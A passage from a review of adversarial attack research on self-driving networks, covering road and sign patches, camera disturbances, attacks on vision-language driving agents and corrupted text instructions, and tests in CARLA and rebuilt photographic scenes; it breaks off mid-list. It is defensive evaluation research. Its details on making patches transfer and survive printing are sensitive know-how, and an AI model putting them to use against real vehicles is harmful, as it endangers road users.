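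A tester who had looked only at the networks' predictions would have reported successful steering attacks on both agents. But the tests don't show that the agents are safe from such attacks. The team calculated from the Leaderboard's routes that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in Town 2. A patch might work in up to 70% of them, and the team tried only two places. The search also did not account for the rules. An attacker who did could aim for a direction just within the permitted deviation and let the error add up over many frames.

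Switching the rules off is still a useful test because it separates the network's sensitivity from the protection the rules provide. Wong and colleagues, citing earlier work, also note that GPS-based corrections can cause errors in ordinary driving. The study lists no steering patch for Rails, which would have been the natural comparison because it has neither GPS targets nor waypoints and so lacks these safeguards.

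### Disturbed cameras on one route

Sahu and colleagues tested two agents that combine cameras with LiDAR. Transfuser predicts waypoints, which a controller turns into commands. Interfuser also predicts where other road users are and what the traffic rules require, and a safety controller uses this information to restrict the car's actions.

The attacks altered the camera images and left the LiDAR and the other sensors alone. All three imitate or extend known attacks on cameras or detectors:

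- Blur imitates an attack with sound waves, which disturb the motion sensors of a camera's image stabiliser.
- Coloured strips imitate electromagnetic interference between the camera's sensor and its processor, at three levels of severity.
- Ghost objects are faint changes, limited to 4 or 8 per pixel value, that are meant to make a detector report things that aren't there.

Tests with blur and interference measure how well an agent handles a degraded image rather than the worst image an attacker could find, because they do not involve a search for the most harmful image. An attacker creating the ghost objects may use a different network but cannot query the agent.

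Each agent drove one 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in Town 1, at 20 frames per second. The team attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about twice per second). The table gives the driving scores under the Leaderboard 1.0 rule. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser scored 74.24.

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | every 4th | every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | every 4th | every 11th |
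|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.47 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, limit 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Interference, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Interference, high | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

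Continuous blur had the clearest effect. Transfuser covered 65% of the route with eleven collisions and three red-light violations, then got stuck. Interfuser covered 9%, drove almost half of that distance outside its lane, and collided twice. Both agents' scores rose steadily as blurred frames became less frequent.

A very different drive can score nearly as low. Under continuous high interference, Transfuser moved about three metres and then stood still until the test ended. It committed no infractions, so its score of 0.3 was low only because it covered so little distance.

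### Irregular scores and single runs

The remaining results are hard to reconcile with the strength of the attacks. When the team altered every fourth frame, Transfuser scored 13 under low interference but 100 under medium and high interference. At the same interval, ghost objects with the smaller limit did more damage than those with the larger limit. Interfuser scored 100 in three attacked runs, well above its score without an attack.

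Interfuser's baseline was low because it ran out of time after 74% of the route in the clean run. It made no mistakes, but it drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily. It finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs. The attacks may have made it less cautious by hiding things it would otherwise have braked for. Alternatively, traffic may have made the clean run unusually slow. Apart from the run with continuous blur, where the car got stuck, Interfuser timed out in two of 18 runs, including the clean one. If those two timeouts had occurred at random, there would have been a one in nine chance that the clean run was among them.

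Repeated runs would settle this, but Sahu and colleagues report one result per setting. The infraction counts are whole numbers, and the standard deviation beside each lane deviation describes variation within a single drive. The team knew that CARLA's runs vary, so they reported traffic violations and route completion instead of comparing drives step by step. This makes the scores less stable, because a single collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect score from 100 to 60. In half of the 36 attacked runs, the agent committed no more than one infraction, so the difference between scores of 60, 70 and 100 in the table is often one event that might not happen again.

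The team suggests that an attack's effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important at the right moment. This is plausible, and would make results vary between repeated runs.

Although the table has only one run per setting, it supports the claim that continuous blur is disastrous for both agents, because the damage is large and follows the same pattern in both. The team would need several clean runs for comparison to rank the three interference levels or to show that attacking twice per second is enough to make driving unsafe.

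In 15 runs per agent under ghost objects and interference, Transfuser had a total of 35 collisions and one red-light violation, while Interfuser had ten collisions and nine red-light violations. This fits the team's view that Interfuser's safety controller helps, at least against collisions. However, the agents also have different networks, and all these runs used the same route. Switching off the safety controller, as Wong and colleagues did with TCP's rules, would test its effect more directly.

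### A detector for disturbed images

Sahu and colleagues also built a small network to detect attacked images. It compares the overlapping views from the left, centre and right cameras, checks each frame against the previous one, and labels the image as clean or as one of the three attacks. It made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

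The detector had trained on the same three attacks it was tested on, which makes its perfect result less impressive. Blur was so obvious that even simple methods found it every time. The team did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. They argue that such an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That argument is reasonable for the two attacks that use those signals, but it does not apply to the ghost objects, where the attacker already controls every pixel and could search for objects that also evade the detector.

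The method also seems poorly suited to detecting patches. A patch on the road is a real object, so overlapping cameras see it in the same place and it moves normally from one frame to the next. It would not break the consistency that the detector checks. The team did not connect the detector to an agent, so it is unknown whether a warning would come early enough, or what the car should do after one.

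### A language-based agent in CARLA

Newer driving networks often include a language model, which lets them take instructions in words or explain what they do. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked one such agent, LMDrive, while it drove in CARLA.

Their method, CAD, attacks the agent without querying it. It uses CLIP, a public network that maps images and texts into a common space, where a picture lies close to a fitting description. The attack uses another language model to generate a wrong driving decision for the scene and the false observations that would lead to it, such as a green light where the light is red. It then changes the image so that CLIP places it closer to this false description and further from the original image. A third term in the attack's objective reverses CLIP's classification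 of the scene as safe or unsafe. Agents with similar image encoders may then misread the picture in a similar way.

The team altered only every fiftieth frame and changed each pixel value by at most 0.1, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit is about 25 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, three to six times the limits for Sahu and colleagues' ghost objects. The team ran each setting three times and reported the mean and its spread. The table includes three of the ten other attacks they tried.

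| Attack | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 ± 0.5 | 59.3 ± 6.7 | 0.86 |
| PGD (repeated gradient steps) | 47.5 ± 1.0 | 56.1 ± 1.6 | 0.87 |
| AnyAttack | 46.9 ± 2.5 | 59.7 ± 3.8 | 0.81 |
| SGA | 42.9 ± 2.2 | 54.9 ± 2.4 | 0.82 |
| CAD | 40.0 ± 0.9 | 54.6 ± 2.1 | 0.77 |

The nine-point drop is much larger than the variation between runs, so CAD probably affects the driving. CAD's three-point lead over SGA is weaker evidence, because SGA's results are spread out and there were only three runs of each. In one example, the car drove off the left side of a straight road and hit a fence, which is the kind of error that TCP's GPS rules prevented.

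The attacks ranked differently when they were tested on a driving agent. When networks answered questions about driving scenes, AnyAttack was on average the strongest of the competing methods, and SGA was one of the weaker ones. In closed-loop driving, SGA did more than twice as much damage as AnyAttack. The change of network may explain part of this difference, because LMDrive, the driving agent, was not among the networks that answered the questions.

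The same team also optimised printed patches for two small robot vehicles. A different language-based network, Dolphins, gave high-level commands such as "keep going straight", and a general language model turned them into wheel speeds and steering angles. With patches on a stop sign and on another robot, the number of routes completed without a collision fell from 13 of 18 to 2 of 18. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 4,000 experiments. Because the comparison was with unpatched objects, the result does not show how much of the fall came from the optimised pattern and how much from covering part of the object.

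### Recommended actions are not driving

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* also tested language-based networks, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in two CARLA scenes. The networks did not drive the car, so the test was not closed-loop. In one scene, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, and the patch is on a bus shelter. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the patch is on a billboard and is meant to make the network advise turning right.

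The team took 8 to 12 frames from each approach, half a second apart, and counted how often the network recommended the dangerous action. The rate was 4% to 6% without the patch and 73.5% to 76.0% with it. The errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row, or three to four seconds. A car at 30 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before the crossing, so a network could be wrong for nearly the whole time the patch is visible.

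These effects are large, and long runs of errors are more worrying than scattered ones. The study calls its tests closed-loop, but its success rate is an open-loop score because it covers only recommendations. The "turn right" advice is comparable to the wrong direction that TCP's network predicted, before any rule or controller could reject it.

In the same group's follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) recorded the scenes in CARLA and then tested every patch on every network. Patches misled the network they were made for in 78.5% to 89.1% of frames and other networks in 64.7% to 79.4%. A patch's success rate on a new network was between 73% and 91% of its rate on its original network.

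This matters for black-box testing because a tester could search for patches on a public network and expect many of them to work on a closed one. OmniDrive's vulnerability score was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins, the most vulnerable network. Fernandez and colleagues describe OmniDrive as partly protected by its different image encoder, but a gap of 0.01 gives little reason to prefer one encoder over another.

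### Corrupted text and a changed path

Language-based agents also take a text instruction, an input that TCP and Transfuser lack. *ReasonBreak* tested Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two NVIDIA vision-language-action networks that write a short justification and predict a path. The team corrupted the instruction with random capital letters, scrambled words and wrong characters, but kept it readable.

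In the closed-loop tests, each network drove through 50 clips in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim. The team measured the car's distance from the recorded human drive with and without the corrupted text. An attack counted as successful if the average increase in this distance over some sufficiently long stretch of the drive exceeded a threshold. The attack succeeded in 36 clips with Alpamayo 1 and in 24 with Alpamayo 1.5.

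Far fewer of these changes were dangerous. With Alpamayo 1, the attacks added only about three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and did so less often under some attacks. An attack can count as successful without making the driving unsafe, for example if the car drives more slowly than the human did or takes a slightly different line.

Variation between simulator runs may also account for some of the success rate. *ReasonBreak* notes that clean runs vary and subtracts the deviation of a clean run to allow for this. But subtracting one variable run from another does not remove the variation, and the test then uses the worst stretch. Scoring a second clean run in the same way would show how often the measure produces a false positive.

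A model's written justification was a poor predictor of how it drove. In the open-loop tests, the team could try up to 100 corruptions per scene. They changed Alpamayo 1's overall justification in 84% of scenes, but the collision rate in those cases fell by 0.9 percentage points. When they instead selected corruptions that changed the path, they succeeded in 34% of scenes, and the collision rate rose by 5.8 points. Similarly, in the patterned-shirt experiments, the number of stop signs SimLingo reported did not predict whether the car stopped.

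Clearly written malicious instructions had little effect on the networks, so the corrupted spelling did more harm than the meaning of the text. Attacks on longer instructions succeeded more often, changing the path 15% of the time with 12 tokens (words or parts of words) and 53% of the time with 51. A simple filter that normalised the text and corrected words from a short list roughly halved the rate at which the justification changed, but it would not protect against a patch in the camera image.

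### Older and newer agents compared

These tests do not show whether language-based agents are more sensitive than older ones, because they use different measures and different alterations. The measures are completed routes for TCP, driving scores for Transfuser and LMDrive, recommendations for Dolphins, and distance from a human drive for Alpamayo. The alterations range from a single patch on the road to a change in the whole image. A direct comparison would need to test an agent such as TCP and one such as LMDrive with the same patch on the same CARLA route, with repeated clean runs and with any rules switched both on and off.

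The kinds of weakness are easier to compare. Both generations can drive badly when an attack disturbs their images, and in both, a changed intermediate output may not affect the driving. In TCP, a GPS rule replaced the wrong direction. In Alpamayo, the path often changed little when the justification changed, even though no rule intervened. That is harder to rely on as a safeguard, because nobody specified when the path should not follow the network's reasoning.

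Corrupted inputs can also slow down a driving network that writes justifications. *ReasonBreak* found corruptions that at least doubled the length of the justification in 25% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 10% for Alpamayo 1.5, and computing time grew in proportion to the length. A simulator in synchronous mode hides this delay because it waits for the network, but on a road, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during each second of writing. To measure the effect of the delay, the tester has to let the simulated traffic continue while the network computes.

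## Patches in scenes rebuilt from real recordings

Most closed-loop tests so far have used towns that artists modelled by hand, where many networks do badly even without a patch. Road tests avoid that problem but are slow to repeat. Testers can instead start from real images and simulate only what they want to change. They can paste a patch into a photograph, or use many photographs to rebuild a scene and move a virtual camera through it.

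### Patches on 14,651 photographed signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) uses the first approach. The benchmark contains 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a public collection from around the world. For each sign, it stores the distortion and lighting changes needed to make a patch look like part of the photograph.

The distortion comes from the sign's outline. A program fits an ellipse or polygon to the outline, picks four reference points such as corners, and computes a homography from them. (Triangular signs have only three usable points, so they get a simpler transform.) For the lighting, the program changes each pixel value $P$ of the patch to

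$$P' = \alpha P + \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and the 20th. Suppose these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5 on a shaded sign. Black in the patch then becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.5, so the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast. Both steps have gradients, so a white-box search can run through them. The team inspected every sign's reference points and corrected the wrong ones.

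To test the realism, researchers photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch, then rendered the patch onto the photographs of the bare signs. The rendered patch's pixel values typically differed from the printed patch's by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison measures how similar the two patches look, but not whether a detector makes the same mistake on both.

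The team then attacked three sign detectors. They optimised one patch per type of sign, using the detector's weights and only five photographs. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

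The smallest patch adds 11 to 18 percentage points, and Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs are less effective than people had believed. That holds for small patches, but the largest pair, which they describe as about the size used in earlier stop-sign attacks, defeats the detectors on at least half of the signs. This pair covers about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign, compared with 9% for the smallest patch, and the main results don't include a plain patch of the same size as a control.

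The low success rates also depend on how little the search could adapt the patch to each sign. As a defence, the team trained second versions of the detectors on patched images, then attacked these with a separate patch for every sign. The success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 17.7% to 28.2% for YOLOF. The defence worked well against the ordinary small patches. The defended Faster R-CNN missed 3.8% of patched signs, compared with 3.1% of clean ones. The defended DINO did better with the patch than without it, which the team attributes to overfitting to patches seen in training.

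### How much earlier pasting methods overstated the attack

Hingun and colleagues also reproduced the simpler method that many earlier studies used. They pasted a clean drawing of each sign at a random place in a background image, rotated it by up to 15 degrees, and put the patch on the drawing. For this comparison they used REAP-S, a version of the benchmark that sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size. The table gives the attack success rate of the smallest patch, counting only signs that the detector found when the patch was absent.

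| Detector | Patch on a drawn sign | Patch on photographed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |

The drawn signs roughly double the success rate. They also change the ranking of which types of sign are easiest to attack, so a tester couldn't correct the results by scaling them down.

Part of the gap comes from the range of signs each patch had to work on, not from realism. A patch for a drawn sign only had to work on one drawing, while a patch for the "circle" group had to work on every kind of round sign. A better test of realism is to keep the photographs and switch off one step of the rendering. Without the lighting step, a patch keeps its full contrast even on a dim sign, which makes it easy to overestimate the attack. Removing that step raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN,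 much more than simplifying the geometry did.

Small patches still made undefended detectors miss more of the photographed signs in REAP-S. According to the table of results, the smallest patch raised the three detectors' miss rates by 23 to 32 percentage points, although the paper's text gives 8 to 12.

### A scene made of coloured blobs

Each photograph in REAP shows its sign from one position. To find out what a detector would see five metres further on, the tester needs a scene that can be viewed from new positions. Gaussian splatting, which Lou and colleagues used to design camouflage, can build one from ordinary photographs:

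1. A program looks for the same points in overlapping photographs and works out where the camera was each time. This also gives a rough cloud of points in space.
2. It places a soft blob at each point.
3. It adjusts the blobs, photograph by photograph, until the rendered views match, and adds blobs where detail is missing.
4. It can then render the blobs from positions where nobody took a photograph.

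To compute a pixel, the renderer sorts the blobs that cover it from front to back and blends their colours:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,a_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - a_j).$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $a_i$ is its opacity at that pixel, which falls from the blob's centre to its edge. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the pixel's colour. A second blob with an opacity of 0.5 supplies half of the remaining 40%, which leaves 20% for whatever is behind it.

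A rebuilt scene looks like the real place because its colours come from photographs, but it is reliable only near the original camera positions. If nobody photographed the back of a parked van, for example, fitting the scene to the photographs does not determine how that side looks. This matters in closed-loop tests, where the car may leave the recorded path. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem for other vehicles by using a generative network to produce a complete car from a single view in a driving recording. The sides missing from that view are plausible guesses, and a detector may respond differently to the real car's sides.

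### Attaching one patch to the rebuilt surface

Yuan and Zhang use splatting to measure a patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it works. They start with photographs of a clean scene and choose one as the anchor view. An existing attack method optimises a flat patch in that image. AdvScene must then put the patch into the splatted scene and keep it unchanged while the camera moves.

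This is difficult because only the anchor view shows what the patched object should look like, and many arrangements of blobs would reproduce that one image. For example, a coloured film floating in front of a stop sign looks right from the anchor position but no longer lines up with the sign when the camera moves sideways.

Pasting the patch onto each finished frame has a similar weakness. *ALLUDE* (2026) points out that placing the patch's corners a couple of pixels off can drastically change its appearance from frame to frame, and that a pasted patch doesn't change with the scene's lighting.

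AdvScene solves the placement problem with two kinds of blobs. It keeps the existing blobs on the object's surface where they are and changes only their colour and opacity. These blobs are too coarse for a detailed pattern, so it adds many small new ones on a plane fitted to the visible front of the object. The new blobs may then move only slightly along the surface and even less away from it.

The fitting compares the inside of the patch with the attacked anchor image and everything outside the patch with the clean scene. From other positions, it penalises any change outside the area the patch should cover.

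Yuan and Zhang also switched these parts off one at a time. Without the new blobs, the average error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. Without the rule that ties the blobs to the surface, the error in the anchor view, which is used for fitting, fell slightly to 0.115, but the depth error in other views rose from 0.124 to 0.135.

### The check against printed patches

Yuan and Zhang compared the rendered patches with printed ones in seven scenes. The objects were three traffic signs (stop, slow and speed limit) and four everyday items: a binder, a laptop, an envelope and a book. For each object, they optimised a patch to make an image classifier output a chosen wrong label. They printed the patch, stuck it on the object and photographed it from many positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene. They then estimated the camera's position for each photograph and rendered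 the scene from the same position.

As a baseline, they also distorted the flat patch to fit the new view and pasted it onto the clean rendered scene. The table gives the attack success rate by distance and viewing angle.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
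| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| all | all | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The overlay is least accurate in close, oblique views. It predicts that the patch works in 59.85% of them, but the printed patch worked in 0.19%. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlaid patch can still look as it would from the front when the camera moves to the side, while a patch on a real surface does not.

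At three metres and beyond, AdvScene overestimates the attack, predicting 42.17% instead of 24.70% in near-frontal views. The team suspects that errors in the reconstruction and in the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels, so it treats only the results at near and middle distances as reliable.

Oddly, the printed patch almost never worked when viewed at over 45 degrees from less than a metre away, but it worked in two thirds of such views from one to three metres. The greater distance is unlikely to explain all of this difference. There were only seven objects, and different ones may make up most of the views in each row, so the table doesn't reliably show how distance alone affects a patch.

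### Why 99.30% is weaker than it sounds

Yuan and Zhang summarise the comparison as "consistency", which they define as

$$1 - |\text{ASR}_{\text{rendered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{printed}}|.$$

Over all the images, the two rates are 45.96% and 45.26%, so the consistency is 99.30%. This measure compares only the overall rates, so an overestimate at long range can cancel an underestimate at close range. It is not the share of images on which the printed and the rendered patch had the same effect. The flat overlay reaches 93.54% on the same measure, despite being wrong by 60 percentage points in one row of the table. Averaging the absolute errors over the eight rows is a fairer comparison, and AdvScene is still clearly ahead, with an average error of 6.3 points against 19.0 for the overlay.

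The printed and rendered patches could have matching success rates in every row and still succeed on different images. If the printed patch succeeded in 45.26% of photographs and the rendered one in 45.96%, the results could agree on between 9% and 99% of the pairs. If their successes were unrelated, they would agree on about half. The close, oblique row is an exception because both rates are near zero, so almost every pair must agree. Since Yuan and Zhang rendered each photograph's exact viewpoint, they could have counted the agreeing pairs directly. This agreement would matter for driving because whether a car stops can depend on a few consecutive frames.

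This check used a Vision Transformer classifier, not a detector or a driving network, and the same classifier was also used to optimise the patches. The 2017 dispute over stop signs showed that a classifier's results can carry over poorly to a detector, so the check supports AdvScene's geometry more than its predictions about cars.

Distance is another obstacle. The car in the earlier example had to begin braking about 20 metres before the stop line, but AdvScene's accuracy was already falling at three metres. At that distance, a laptop 30 centimetres wide looks more than twice as wide as a 75-centimetre stop sign does at 20 metres through the same camera.

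### Traffic signs in Waymo recordings

Yuan and Zhang then rebuilt 28 scenes with traffic signs from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. In each scene, they added a patch covering 20% of the sign and tested whether it hid the sign from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. They rendered 2,457 views of each scene, changing the camera's direction, position and lens settings one at a time. They report the results as attack gain.

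The patch worked in some views, but its gain fell more quickly than in a parallel test with 59 scenes of everyday objects from the CO3D dataset. The envelopes were also lopsided. A car passes a sign on one side, so the anchor view already shows the sign at an angle. Moving the camera one way makes the sign more slanted or pushes it towards the edge of the image, while moving it the other way does not. An envelope measured from the front, with equal angles to the left and right, would not show this asymmetry.

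The two detectors also had different envelopes for the same views. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 relies more on local texture and RT-DETR more on context, but did not test this. Because the envelopes differ, two detectors with the same success rate in one view may differ considerably over a whole approach.

These findings about the shape of the envelope are less certain than the results for printed patches. The team did not physically check patches that hide signs from detectors. They measured distance in the Waymo scenes relative to the anchor view, but a car's camera rarely comes within three metres of a roadside sign, so most of these views are probably outside the range where the check went well.

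Changing one condition at a time also misses how conditions change together on a drive. If a sign stands three metres to the side of the car's path, the car sees it at about 6 degrees from 30 metres away and at 31 degrees from five metres away. A patch might still fool the network when only the distance or only the angle changes, but fail when both change.

### Which design choices widened the envelope

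Yuan and Zhang also used the CO3D scenes to compare ways of designing a patch. They optimised each version in the anchor view, then viewed it from the same set of positions. Without expectation over transformation, the patches hardly worked outside the anchor view. Sampling rotations, shifts and changes of scale and perspective during optimisation substantially widened the range of positions from which the patches worked, while sampling only blur and noise barely widened it.

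Setting the weight of the penalty on unprintable colours to zero or to five times its usual value made little difference to the envelope. This is some evidence that limiting a pattern to printable colours does not make a network look less sensitive, at least for these classifiers. However, the rendered scenes do not simulate ink, so they cannot show how much of its effect a patch made without the penalty would lose when printed.

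Patches made for one scene mostly failed in others. A patch optimised on one book produced the chosen label on a different book hardly more often than no patch. Hingun and colleagues optimised each patch on several photographs, and their patches did work across signs of the same type. The failure in CO3D may therefore result from using a single anchor view, and it doesn't rule out patches that work in many scenes.

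### Driving through a rebuilt street

AdvScene moves a camera along positions chosen in advance, so its tests are open-loop. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) closes the loop by combining splatting with CARLA. It turns a recorded drive into a CARLA scene, with the road layout from OpenStreetMap and parked cars in their recorded positions. CARLA computes how the car moves. At each step, the driving network receives an image of the blob scene from the car's current position instead of CARLA's own camera image.

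The team tested this on a 450-metre residential street in Munich, with three bends and parked cars that narrow the lane. The network was NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which turns a camera image into a steering command, and a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The team ran the network three times on the real street, three times with splatted images and three times with ordinary CARLA images.

| Measure | Real street | Splatted images | CARLA images |
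|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of route driven | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Samples outside the real driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.167 | 0.867 | – |

With CARLA's images, the car left the road twice and crashed once. The failure rate was already 100% without a patch, so a tester could not have measured a patch's attack gain there. With splatted images, the failure rate without a patch was zero, as on the real street, so a tester could measure any increase a patch caused.

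The test had only three runs per condition, all on one street. If the type of image made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the CARLA group 5% of the time. In the splatted drives, the car also spent two thirds of its time outside the corridor of the real drives, where it was 0.49 metres out on average, and its steering was about a quarter smoother than in the real drives. On a street with parked cars, half a metre can determine whether a patch that pulls the car to one side causes a collision.

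Jannussi and colleagues tested no adversarial inputs, and their rebuilt street has no moving traffic. A natural next experiment would be to attach a patch to a sign or parked car with AdvScene's method, let a network drive past it in Cam2Sim, and repeat the drive on a closed street with a printed copy of the patch.

### Adversarial inputs in other rebuilt driving scenes

Larger simulators of this kind exist. *HUGSIM* (2024) uses splatting to rebuild more than 70 recorded sequences, including some from Waymo, and lets a network drive through them in over 400 scenarios. These scenarios are hard for networks even without an attack. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) ran a planner in 436 HUGSIM scenarios it had not trained on, and it completed 47% of the route on average. A patch test in HUGSIM would need to run every scenario without the patch as well, and could measure little in those where the car already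 fails.

Adversarial tests in realistic images often change the traffic instead of the appearance of objects, and such tests do not isolate sensitivity to adversarial examples. According to *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), NeuroNCAP changes rebuilt scenes by inserting vehicles that follow hazardous paths. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two end-to-end networks, UniAD and VAD, drove well in ordinary generated traffic but did worse when other cars behaved aggressively.

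Sarva, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adv3D*, came closer to measuring it. They rebuilt 100 real 20-second motorway scenes from LiDAR recordings. In each scene they changed the shape of the nearest car ahead and let a complete driving system respond. The shapes came from a model fitted to many real types of vehicle, so they could not include the strange meshes of earlier LiDAR attacks. They searched for shapes using Bayesian optimisation, which does not need gradients from the driving system, with a score that combined errors in detection and predicted movement with uncomfortable driving.

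The researchers ran the search once in open loop and once in closed loop, then tested both sets of shapes in closed loop. System A detects separate objects, while system B predicts which areas are occupied. The perception score is average precision for A and the corresponding measure of occupied areas for B. Jerk is the rate at which the car's acceleration changes, in m/s³.

| Shapes | A: perception | A: jerk | B: perception | B: jerk |
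|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.2 | 0.331 | 83.1 | 0.315 |
| From open-loop search | 88.3 | 0.337 | 85.7 | 0.424 |
| From closed-loop search | 80.1 | 0.401 | 78.8 | 0.431 |

For system A, the open-loop search found almost nothing, while the closed-loop search lowered the perception score by eight points. A tester who had searched only on fixed recordings would have thought the system insensitive to the shape of the car ahead. For system B, the open-loop shapes made the drive almost as jerky as the closed-loop ones did, even though they improved the perception score. The advantage of a closed-loop search therefore differed between the two systems, and a tester who looked only at perception scores would have missed the effect on B's driving. The driving measures concern comfort, so they don't show that any of the shapes would cause a crash.

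An unrelated work with the same name, *Adv3D* (2023), stores an adversarial object as a neural radiance field and renders it into driving scenes. The object lowers 3D detectors' confidence in other objects nearby, but the paper does not test its effect on driving. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues optimised patterns in a reconstruction of an indoor track and tested how they affected driving.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches on current end-to-end planners, using recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. On one recording, a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners. A random patch also had a 100% success rate against one planner, GTRS-AUG, without increasing collisions, so the success measure evidently counted harmless changes in the path.

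Across all the recordings, the patches lowered the score of another planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%. Changing the camera images directly made the same planner drive much worse, so *Off the Rails* attributes the patches' small effect to the difficulty of finding one patch that works everywhere.

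## What physical tests say about simulated results

Even in a street rebuilt from photographs, a computer draws the patch and calculates how the car moves. Researchers call the difference between a simulated test and the same test in the physical world the reality gap. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where a real car would fail but the simulated one doesn't, from false alarms, where the simulated car fails but a real one wouldn't. When the failures come from an attack, false confidence makes the measured sensitivity too low and false alarms make it too high.

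### Where simulation and the road differ

Printers and paint change a pattern's colours, so a simulator that shows exactly the colours chosen by the search tends to make the network look too sensitive. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues' small car drove far off its line when a program inserted the pattern into the camera feed, but much less far when the camera filmed the pattern on a monitor. Some patterns still work well when printed. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a printed road patch changed a lane-centring system's steering about as much as the digital version did. The pattern contained only shades of grey, which probably made it easier to print accurately.

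Leaving out lighting can raise or lower the measured sensitivity. Hingun and colleagues found with photographed signs that a patch keeps its full contrast, and so looks more effective than it is, when the test images don't include lighting effects. If lighting is left out only during the search for the adversarial pattern, the pattern is fitted to images that never occur and the network looks less sensitive than it is, as Zhou and colleagues' car textures showed.

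A real camera adds noise, compresses the image and adjusts its brightness. These changes should weaken faint patterns more than coarse ones, so tests on clean simulated images probably overstate a network's sensitivity to faint alterations. The changes seem to have little effect on large patches. *Dirty Road Can Attack* tested JPEG compression, added noise, blur and two other image filters as defences. At settings that did not disrupt normal driving, the road patches still succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases.

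Small rendering errors matter more at long range, and AdvScene overestimated the success of printed patches beyond three metres. Physical tests can also misrepresent distance. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper and found that they worked less often from further away. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so at five metres it looks about as wide as a 75-centimetre stop sign at 18 metres.

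An inaccurate model of the car's motion can also raise or lower the score. A simulated car that turns too sharply leaves its lane sooner after a wrong command, but it recovers sooner after a correct one.

Most simulated agents lack some of a production car's software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that three of four production cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. A simulation without this memory overstates sensitivity to patches that hide a sign, because the real car needs to recognise the sign only once. It also understates sensitivity to patterns that imitate a sign, because a single false detection stays in the real car's memory.

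### One small car, four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap directly, though without adversarial inputs. They used a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle with a camera and a depth sensor, on indoor tracks. They tested it in four ways:

- In simulation, the computer supplies both the sensor data and the car's motion.
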